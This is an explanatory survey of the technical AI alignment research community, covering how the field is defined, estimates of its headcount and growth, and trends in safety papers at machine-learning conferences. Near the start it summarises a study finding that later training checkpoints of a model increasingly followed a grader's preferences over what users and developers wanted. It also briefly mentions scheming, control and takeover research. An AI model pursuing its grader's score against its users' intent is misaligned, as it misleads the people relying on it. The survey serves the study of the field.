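# The alignment research community: its size, concentration and training pipelines

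## Who belongs to the alignment research community

Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its researchers work at AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities, and many share mentors, funders and discussion sites. Most published figures cover a somewhat wider field, technical AI safety, which also includes technical work against other dangers, such as people misusing a model.

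The alignment problem comes from how developers make modern AI systems. They train a language model on a great deal of text instead of writing its behaviour by hand. They then reinforce the answers that a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores highly. The model may learn to do what the developers wanted, or to do whatever scores well. As long as both produce the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one it learned.

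*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026) tests whether a model is pursuing a high score or trying to do what its users and developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reasoned that a model pursuing its score should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. They changed those beliefs by training the model further on invented documents that present the new belief as fact. Changing only its beliefs about the grader would not be enough, because a model that learns the grader prefers one style of writing loops in code may switch to that style to raise its score, or because it infers that the user would like it too. The researchers therefore taught the model that the grader prefers one thing and the users or developers want another, and observed which preference it followed.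 They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run, and the later versions followed the grader's preference more. That run included no safety training, so the result is evidence of what reward training can do when nothing counteracts it, but weaker evidence about released products.

A project like this usually belongs to a research agenda, a set of questions and methods that a group pursues over years. Researchers in interpretability, for instance, study a model's internal computations to explain its outputs. Those in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. In debate, one proposed method of scalable oversight, two copies of a model argue over an answer, and a person who could not have judged the answer directly decides which copy won. Researchers can test such a method on a task that the model does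 better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, who then judges whether the supervision worked.

### Governance, ethics and reliability

AI governance deals with the laws, standards and company rules around AI systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, distinguishes policy research from safety research by its immediate aim. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, policy research generally tries to give other people incentives to build safer systems, while safety research works on how to build them. For example, drafting a law that requires a test for deception is governance, while designing the test is technical work.

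The line between safety and AI ethics is harder to draw. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and tangible harms from AI, while the safety papers dealt mainly with risks that their authors anticipate from growing capabilities. Both sets included concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. For ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the full proceedings of two conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers, which means that a paper counted as safety research partly because of who wrote it.

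General machine-learning work on reliability also uses the word "alignment", in a different sense. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings:

- *Task reliability*: the system does what its users or developers ask of it. A model that invents fewer facts is better aligned in this sense.
- *Social judiciousness*: the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends. This is close to the concern of AI ethics.
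- *Takeover avoidance*: the system does not pursue undesirable goals of its own in the world. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work of this kind, and academics and companies then stretched it.

These aims can conflict. A researcher who cares about reliability will welcome a model that makes fewer factual errors and understands its situation better. A researcher who fears a takeover may object that, without a specific countermeasure, the same improvements help a misaligned model deceive its overseers. Jha and colleagues give examples of such conflicts but don't measure how often they arise, and they acknowledge that some projects, such as filtering training data, serve several aims at once.

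### A disputed boundary

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out three rival conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and manages hazards in engineered systems. It therefore excludes philosophical arguments about what goals a very capable machine would have.

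Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception on two grounds. It explains why such different topics belong together, since adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail) has no deep connection to catastrophe, yet everyone counts it as central safety work. It should also reduce harm, because a community that adopted it would rank projects by expected benefit and would not dismiss present-day harms in advance. The second argument depends heavily on their stipulation that the community with the broad definition ranks projects correctly. A community that does so will do better than one that does not, however each defines its field. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophe would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority.

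Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that two papers can report similar experiments on a present-day model while only one presents its results as a lesson about future, more capable systems. That lesson needs an extra premise, that what holds for today's models will hold for future ones. They expect the researchers who state this premise to be those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception. A count of researchers based on that conception would therefore include only the paper that draws the lesson, even though the experiments are similar.

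Counts of safety research can depend on how papers are classified and found. For a 2026 project, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model sorted every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences by title and abstract. Interpretability went into the safety class, while "explainable AI", an older label for closely related work, went into a neighbouring class with reliability. That boundary is described in the project's write-up as "inherently fuzzy", and because the model saw only titles and abstracts, a paper's wording can decide its class. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected company papers through title keywords and links on company websites. A reader who knew the area found that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work from the period. An update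 from Anthropic was included because Anthropic's website listed it as a paper.

Two further sources fall between the extremes. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted staff at organisations he judged to work on AI safety. Arb Research, a consultancy, publishes a yearly catalogue of technical AI safety agendas, with a note on how each is supposed to help. At the narrow end, *PSA*, a June forum post by Nguyen and Barnett (2026), counted only direct work on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people.

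| Source | Counts as in the field | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Robustness, explainability, bias, monitoring, alignment with human intentions | Most policy research, most privacy work, research agendas |
| McAleese | Alignment, interpretability, security, evaluations | Policy, governance and advocacy, which he counts separately |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Interpretability, alignment training, robustness, red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find faults), oversight | Truthfulness and reliability, explainable AI, fairness |
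| Arb Research | Technical work to prevent large unintended harms from future systems | Security, misuse, policy, general capability tests |
| Nguyen and Barnett | Direct work on aligning superintelligent systems | Capability evaluations, risk assessment, control, most work on current models |

These differences in definition change what gets counted. McAleese told a reader that his technical count covers misuse as well as misalignment, so it includes a start-up that sells protection against attacks on models. Arb Research would leave that start-up out. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses a broad definition and counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The narrower conference definition yields 2,328 papers from 2019 to 2026, which is a higher share (4.2%) but of a much smaller and more recent pool, so neither figure corrects the other.

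The narrowest count in the table drew the sharpest dispute. Nguyen and Barnett listed the Alignment Research Center (a small theoretical group), parts of Google DeepMind, probably one newly announced organisation, and some scattered individuals. They did not say that everyone else was making a mistake, and they later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative". One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work, since techniques for supervising and understanding today's models will probably remain important as models improve. Another objected that Nguyen and Barnett seemed to disqualify any work that involves a current model. A third reconstructed the case for the narrow count, which is that results from a weak system may be poor evidence about a strong one, and that people trying to align current systems will drift towards methods that depend on the system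 being weak.

Estimates of the alignment field's size depend on whether researchers accept the premise, identified by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, that lessons from present systems carry over to future ones. Those who accept it count hundreds of people or more, while those who doubt it count a few dozen at most. Counting researchers can't show whether the premise is true, so every headcount needs an explicit definition of who belongs to the field.

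### From a fringe concern to a field

Modern alignment research grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without an academic post who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued in essays that a machine able to improve itself could escape human control. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses everything within reach to do so. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought such arguments to a wide audience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics stayed away from the subject. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently academics regarded it as "very fringe".

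Companies took it up early. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded five years later, attracted people who hoped to build very capable AI for everyone's benefit, and both set up safety teams. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast the worry as questions that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda. (ETO's rules leave out research agendas, so on a strict reading this paper might not count as safety research.)

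Growth was slow until about 2020 and fast afterwards. McAleese's list has 69 technical organisations and research groups, 53 of which date from 2021 or later, though a list compiled in 2025 probably omits some early groups that closed. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, the same year that Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center started. The British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Some of the new organisations grew out of older ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI.

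Today alignment researchers work in several kinds of institution. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, employ safety teams with access to models that outsiders cannot study. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR rely largely on grants. Governments run testing institutes. Professors lead university groups, such as Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley and David Bau's at Northeastern, and start-ups such as Goodfire try to build a business on interpretability. A few researchers work alone. Many newcomers enter through a fellowship, where they do research under a mentor for weeks or months, usually for pay. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars).

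Headcounts usually cover the labs' safety teams and the nonprofits, institutes and university groups dedicated to AI safety, which can be called the core organisations. Totals are given in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two half-time researchers count as one. A wider field of researchers publishes on safety topics without belonging to a core organisation or receiving funding from one. The conference project could connect only about 600 of some 2,300 safety papers to a safety organisation or funder on its list. The project calls that figure a lower bound, but the wider field probably still writes most of the safety papers at those conferences.

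People in the core of the field often know one another, while a professor in the wider field who publishes one robustness paper a year may never meet any of them. Transformer, an online publication whose main funder also supports much of the field, warned that when researchers and funders share a few buildings in a few cities, they may mistake groupthink for truth. Whether the warning is right depends on how small the field is, how closely its members are linked, and whether small size and close links make a group's errors worse.

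## How many people work on technical alignment

According to published counts, about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2020 and about 600 in 2025, though looser guesses are in the thousands. Most of the careful estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who counted the field in 2022 and again in 2025, and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Both estimate the size of technical AI safety as a whole.

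### Counts made in 2022 and 2023

In its 2022 profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours estimated that around 300 people worked directly on reducing the risk that AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. About two thirds of them, roughly 200 people, did technical research. The estimate of the total drew on AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, and had a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500.

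In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) made a low, middle and high guess for each organisation he listed. He used staff pages where they existed, and otherwise information from people who worked there, author lists or LinkedIn. The middle guesses add up to 277 technical FTEs and 86 non-technical ones, which he rounded to 300 and 100. His range for the technical total, 99 to 558, runs from the sum of the low guesses to the sum of the high ones, so each end assumes he erred in the same direction for every organisation. If the errors were independent, the plausible range would be much narrower. Errors in defining the field aren't independent, though, because a definition that is too narrow is applied to every organisation.

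Eighty of the 277 belonged to no listed organisation, including independent researchers, fellowship participants and graduate students. To count them, McAleese went through six months of authors on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, and looked up each one to avoid counting people twice.

80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 people in December 2022, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, attributed the rise to a better estimate and reported no notable change in the number of researchers. He estimated the technical workforce in three ways. Going through AI Watch organisation by organisation gave a mean of 196 technical FTEs. A method adapted from the researcher Gavin Leech, which adds a share of academic computer science, gave 580. McAleese's list, slightly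 re-sorted, gave 267. The geometric mean of the three is about 312. The same calculation for governance and strategy gives about 107, and the sum is close to the published 400.

One of Hilton's three inputs was McAleese's count, so their agreement on about 300 technical people is weaker confirmation than it seems. The method that gives weight to academia gave an estimate two to three times as high as each of the other two, with a 90% interval of 125 to 1,848. Much of the uncertainty about the field's size already came from the question of how many university researchers to include.

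Hilton left out people still training for the work, engineers whose systems might be used for safety research but were not designed for it, and work that reduces the risk only indirectly. He estimated that there were around 800 support staff, but the interval of 2 to 2,357 is so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative. He spent about two days on the whole analysis and thought more time would not help much, since the problem would be very neglected under any plausible estimate.

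### The September 2025 count

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese compiled a new, longer list of organisations by searching the web, partly with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that compiles reports from web pages. He then visited each organisation's site himself, looked at its team page, LinkedIn and output, and made what he called "an intuitive guess". For the large labs, he relied on research agendas and publications, and tried to count the teams that do technical safety or interpretability full time.

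His total was 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations, after he removed three that had closed in 2024. A separate list of 49 policy, governance and advocacy organisations came to about 500 more FTEs. Unlike in 2022, he gave no range for any row or for the total.

An early correction gives some idea of how rough the figures are. The first version of the post gave a total of 620 technical FTEs. A reader noticed that it listed Apart Research, which runs research sprints for newcomers, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The corrected version lists it once, with 30.

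McAleese assigned each organisation's whole staff to a single category. The organisations listed as active add up to 190 FTEs in a miscellaneous group (mostly empirical work that spans several topics), 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 82 in language model safety. The remaining 110 are spread over a dozen small categories. These totals are only a rough guide to what people do. For example, all of Anthropic's 40 FTEs count as interpretability, although Anthropic also works on other kinds of safety.

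### How fast the field has grown

To estimate growth, McAleese gave each organisation a founding year, added up the FTEs of all organisations active in each year from 2010 to 2025, and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The estimated growth rate is 21% a year for FTEs and 24% for the number of organisations. At 21% a year, the number of FTEs doubles about every 3.6 years.

His two published counts give a faster rate. The count doubled from 300 to 604 in three years, which is growth of about 26% a year. Starting from the unrounded 277 gives 30% a year.

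The two methods disagree because McAleese knew each organisation's size only in 2025 and, for his curve, used that size for every year since its founding. The curve therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year a handful of people founded the company. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 objected that the estimate of about 50 for that year was too high, and remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to his use of 2025 sizes.

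Adding up the rows of the published list by founding date gives 56 FTEs in 2015, 108 in 2016, 154 in 2020, 386 in 2022 and 522 in 2023. The field appears to nearly double between 2015 and 2016 because five groups founded in 2016, including OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, are counted at the size they had nine years later. The curve therefore reflects when organisations opened and closed, but not the hiring in between.

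This makes the fitted growth rate too low, because it counts today's staff in earlier years. If the field had 30 people in 2015, as the reader remembered, it grew by about 35% a year to reach 604; if it had 56, it grew by about 27%. The reader may have been using a narrower definition than McAleese, in which case 35% is too high. The reconstructed totals also rise too slowly between 2022 and 2025, by 16% a year, compared with 26% for the two counts McAleese actually made.

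The 26% growth estimate is also uncertain. Groups with roughly 140 of the 604 FTEs already existed in 2022, according to McAleese's founding dates, but were missing from that year's technical list, so some of the apparent growth comes from a more thorough search. But the 2022 total included 80 people outside the listed organisations and the 2025 list includes almost none, which makes growth look smaller than it was. Nobody has measured the size of either error, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of 20 to 30% a year.

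Another reader thought the data were starting to look like an S-curve, with growth levelling off in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September and that the year's remaining new organisations were missing. That is probably right, and the shortcut also contributes to the apparent slowdown. The reconstructed totals grow by just 4% from 2024 to 2025, but they do not include any expansion at Anthropic, METR or other existing groups.

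### Is 604 too low?

Most of the criticism of the 2025 count was that it missed people. McAleese listed the Center for Human-Compatible AI with 10 FTEs (25 in his 2022 list), but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. The researcher added that the count left out many Chinese groups, including some that describe their work as AI safety, and that the method really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. It therefore omits professors and doctoral students who work on safety full time in ordinary computer-science departments. McAleese accepted this, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods, whom his method would leave out entirely.

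He had suspected for some time that the people missing from the count were at universities. When asked on a forum in 2024 about an old estimate of 400 people in the field, he wrote that the number of academics had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the true figure could be much higher than his model implied.

The estimates for the frontier labs are also weak. The list gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, a total of 85. One reader was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating the numbers at labs that had grown quickly, and that many of their staff might work on safety part of the time.

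In March 2026, Olson (2026) published a much larger rough estimate for the labs in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15.

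A gap that wide must come from different definitions. Mentat notes that the column's total has no clear definition of safety work, and a lab's safety staff may include people who enforce usage rules or build content filters, whom McAleese would not count as researchers. Replacing his 85 with Olson's 373 would raise the technical total from 604 to about 890, so the definition used for four companies can increase the estimate for the whole field by almost half.

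One commenter tried to estimate the undercount from how much estimates for past years had risen. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical AI safety in 2016, but by 2025 he thought that more than 100 had. The commenter suggested that each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, so today's count must also be missing people. Judging by the size of past revisions, correcting for this would add 50 to 100% to the 2025 count, for a total of about 900 to 1,200.

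McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions: he had included more organisations, which supports the commenter, and he had changed the model. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, while in 2025 he used its present size for every year it had existed. That change inflates the estimates for all past years but doesn't affect the newest one, so the revisions it caused are not evidence that 604 is too low.

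Comparing the lists gives a rough separation of the two. The groups that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list had about 140 FTEs in 2025, half of the 277 he counted in 2022. The groups were probably smaller in 2022, and some of their members were probably among the 80 people he counted individually, so newly found organisations explain a shortfall of at most 50% in the 2022 count. An undercount near the lower end of the commenter's range is plausible for 2025 too, but for the true number to be double the count, people would also have to be missing from somewhere else, such as the labs or the universities.

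The lists also contain some overcounting. The technical list includes 20 FTEs at MATS and 10 at a London hub for training programmes, and some of these people presumably organise research without doing any. Overcounting is probably greater in the non-technical list. It includes 25 FTEs at a Cambridge institute where a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant, and McAleese acknowledged that he may have overestimated such groups.

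### Estimates since September 2025

Nobody appears to have published a full recount in 2026. If the count of 604 keeps growing at 21 to 26% a year, it will reach about 770 to 810 by December 2026, without correcting for any of the omissions. An earlier projection was too low. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, a fifth fewer than the 604 he then counted, although his longer list explains some of the difference.

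The size of one training programme, MATS, suggests that the list was missing people. In its introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, the podcast The Cognitive Revolution put the number of MATS alumni at about 446 by January 2026. If only half of them did technical safety work full time, they would equal more than a third of the list's total of 604.

80,000 Hours now gives higher figures than McAleese, though without a published method. Its career guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the number of people working on alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". (Control means keeping a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.) In a separate article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours says McAleese's combined total of 1,100 is probably an undercount because it covers only organisations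 that explicitly call their work AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people, including people in policy, focus on the most important risks from advanced AI.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an undated reply to a reader that he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment. He based this on his knowledge of the organisations. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, but that these were still unpublished.

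| Source | Date | Technical | Technical and non-technical | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | 2022 | about 200 | about 300 | 100–1,500 (both) |
| *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* | 2022 | 277 | 363 | 99–558 (technical) |
| Hilton | January 2023 | about 300 | about 400 | 200–1,000 (both) |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | September 2025 | 604 | about 1,100 | none |
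| 80,000 Hours (career guide) | undated | about 1,000 (alignment and control) | – | none |

Most of this evidence fits an estimate of around 1,000 people working on technical alignment by late 2026. That figure comes from carrying McAleese's list forward and adding a modest allowance for groups he missed. A count of several thousand would have to include many academics and lab employees who work on safety but don't belong to a dedicated team.

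### Comparison with capabilities staff

Safety researchers often compare their numbers with the far larger group working on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. In a 2022 Twitter thread cited in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Todd estimated that about 100 people worked on safety and more than 100,000 on capabilities. McAleese thought the second figure was much too high because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art, but he agreed that capabilities researchers almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers.

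A commenter on the 2025 count argued that the gap was also widening. According to figures the commenter quoted, OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers doubled roughly every two years. Tripling in four years is growth of 32% a year, and doubling every two years is 41%. The commenter concluded that capabilities work was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for safety. If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would halve in a little over six years.

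The comparison understates safety's growth relative to capabilities. The capabilities figures consist largely of hiring at existing companies, which McAleese's curve leaves out. They also count all employees, including the sales staff, lawyers and customer support that a company hires when it starts selling a popular product. If safety grew by 26% a year, the ratio would take about ten years to halve, and at 35% it would not fall.

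McAleese's estimates for the labs don't settle whether the ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff is getting worse. His figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic add up to 55 in 2022 and 85 in 2025, or about 16% growth a year, which would mean that safety teams had grown much more slowly than their companies. But his low and high estimates for the three labs in 2022 add up to 15 and 150, a range wide enough to be consistent with either rapid growth or a steep decline. The claim that capabilities staff greatly outnumber safety staff is well supported, but the evidence that the ratio is getting worse is much weaker.

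Other commenters asked whether 600 people was a lot or a little for such a problem. One pointed to the 690,900 full-time equivalent green jobs in Britain in 2023, and another replied that most of those jobs are not in research. McAleese instead compared the field with focused technical projects. He cited about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, figures he got from ChatGPT with web search, and took them as a sign that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. The comparison holds only if alignment resembles those projects, which had a clear endpoint and methods that could be divided among many laboratories. A commenter answered that even if a few thousand people might be enough, having too few would be much worse than having too many.

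### How many work on the core problem

*PSA* traces Nguyen and Barnett's claim that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence to a conversation with someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community did this work. An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, described the same mistake in observers who see from a distance how many people seem worried about AI and assume that plenty of researchers must be working on the problem.

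McAleese's list, compiled for another purpose, provides a check on the claim. The two categories closest to the narrow definition are agent foundations, which studies goals and decision-making in the abstract, and theoretical AI safety. Together they have four active groups and 12 FTEs, or 2% of the total. Theorists inside Google DeepMind and people who work alone would add some more. The evaluation groups, which Nguyen and Barnett place outside direct alignment work, have 100 FTEs.

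The commenter who put direct alignment work at a few hundred people was therefore including a large part of McAleese's list. This commenter agreed that methods meant to work at any level of capability had received much less investment than gradual improvements, and said this was because many researchers now hope to align systems slightly better than people and then continue with those systems' help. On that plan, supervising and understanding current models is the first stage of the work. The commenter was willing to separate research that detects misalignment from research that reduces it, but would still call both alignment. One example was building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result.

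The replies also showed that the narrow definition was unclear. It could mean methods that work at every level of capability, or methods that work on the first superintelligent systems for long enough that those systems can help align their successors. The second goal may be much easier, and more of today's work is relevant to it. Nguyen and Barnett had counted some of Google DeepMind's research on debate, but one respondent pointed out that debate does not scale indefinitely and so does not meet the first, stricter definition.

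Another commenter explained why so few people do theory. Five years earlier, many researchers had expected that building very capable AI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, which would also show how to steer the AI. Developers then got most of the way to very capable AI with more data, more computing power and trial and error, so abstract work no longer had an obvious role. The commenter who had defended the broader count partly disagreed, because the Alignment Research Center intends to apply its theory directly to language models.

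Under the narrow definition, the field is small enough that one organisation can substantially change its size. McAleese lists MIRI's technical research as ending in 2024, when the institute turned towards advocacy. Its 10 FTEs had made up almost half of his total for agent foundations and theory.

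## How much alignment research is published, and who is behind it

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. It also reports that most of the additional papers came from researchers with no known tie to a safety organisation or funder. Because it counts papers instead of staff, it includes university researchers whom headcounts tend to miss.

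### Safety papers at three conferences

The project covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the conferences ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted them into safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Each safety paper then received one of 17 topic labels and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it.

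| Conference year | Safety share | Number of safety papers | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 count is incomplete, but the share can probably still be compared with earlier years because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers. Conference growth explains little of the increase, since at the 2019 share there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. The 25-fold rise in the share since 2019 is imprecise because it starts from nine papers, so a few classification errors in that year would change it a lot. The eightfold rise since 2022 is more reliable.

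*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), mainly a study of whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, found nearly the same trend in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including ones on language processing and AI ethics. The safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when safety papers outnumbered ethics papers 1,282 to 1,213. Silva had a model read the 3,172 safety candidates a second time and drop those in which safety was a side issue, which left 2,182. To check the first sorting, Silva had a model from a different family repeat it on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper (as either safety or ethics) or drop it.

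The two projects are only partly independent. Both used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, and the second project includes all three conferences from the first. Their agreement is good evidence that the trend does not depend on one prompt or one set of conferences, but it doesn't show whether their safety class is the right one.

### How the definition changes the trend

Under a broader definition, safety's share of papers has grown much more slowly. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about neglected risks such as deskilling and addiction, counts over 2,000 safety papers in 2025 at the same three conferences and those of the Association for Computational Linguistics. That was about 12% of all papers at these conferences, up from about 9% in 2022. Over the same three years, the narrower class grew from 1.0% to 6.1% of papers at the three conferences.

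Part of this difference may come from a change in what researchers study. Under Silva's rules, a paper on attacks against a language model counts as safety, while one on attacks against a narrow image classifier counts as reliability. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to language models would therefore have moved into the safety class without changing their aims or methods. Nobody has measured how much of the growth came from such switches, and subtracting one trend from the other would not show it, because *Brainrot* used a different set of conferences and its own list of risks.

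ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers an earlier period and looks at AI research as a whole. ETO counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 and estimated growth of 315%, so yearly output roughly quadrupled. Safety still made up about 2% of AI research, because the rest grew quickly too. When ETO moved the period forward by a year, the share was the same and growth was 312%.

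These figures are a poor measure of alignment research in particular, because the prominent research clusters that ETO found include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. The classifier also makes mistakes. ETO trained it partly on labels from simple rules, such as keyword matches, and kept a rule if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were labeled correctly.

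| Source | Papers searched | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine-learning conferences | 1.0% (2022) | 6.1% (2025) |
| Silva | Ten conferences | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| *Brainrot* | The three conferences and language-processing ones | about 9% (2022) | about 12% (2025) |
| ETO | English-language AI research | about 2% (2017–2022) | about 2% (2018–2023) |

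ETO defines safety broadly, but its share is lower than the recent conference shares because it is a share of a much larger and more varied literature. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports, for example, that roughly a tenth of English-language AI research applies AI to medicine. Few of those papers would be about safety. All four sources report fast growth in the number of safety papers. Whether safety's share of AI research has also grown depends on how safety is defined and which research is counted in the total.

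### What the papers are about

Interpretability is the largest topic at the three conferences, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286) come next, and the four topics together account for 73% of the papers. Silva found a similar concentration, with interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training making up 72%.

Research aimed directly at the most severe dangers is rare at these conferences. The three-conference project found 55 papers on evaluating dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on control and 3 on biological risk, together 4% of the total. The same four topics make up about 1% of Silva's safety papers. Interpretability and oversight research may also help against those dangers, so these percentages are a minimum for relevant work.

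The two projects reached different results for the early years. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva found that interpretability and closely related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% by 2025, while agent foundations fell from 18% to under 1%. One dataset has only 26 safety papers for 2020 and the other has 34, so a few decisions about what counts as robustness could explain the difference, and neither dataset is a good guide to what the field worked on before 2023.

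### Which organisations and funders appear

For a second analysis, the three-conference project's researchers drew up a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders and searched the full text of the safety papers for those names. A language model classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. It also chose a primary organisation for each paper, the one presumed to have led the work.

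MATS is the primary organisation on the most papers (48), followed by Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal (46), and Google DeepMind (42). If every affiliation counts, the frontier labs come first, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

The rankings differ mainly because lab employees often co-author papers that other people lead. A company is the primary organisation only if its own authors led the paper, but a fellowship can be the primary organisation even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. If a MATS fellow writes a paper with a mentor at Anthropic, the paper counts for MATS in the first ranking and for Anthropic only in the second. Google DeepMind led 42 of the 107 papers on which it appears.

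Mila ranks high partly because of the classification rules. The classifier was more likely to choose a non-corporate organisation as primary, and it credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. According to the project's researchers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have gained significantly from the same treatment, so the order of the top three means little. The more useful result is that a training programme produces about as many of these papers as a leading lab's own researchers.

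Dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions avoids having to choose a lead institution. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used this method for generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. Before this adjustment, the sample had 795 academic and 383 corporate papers on safety and reliability.

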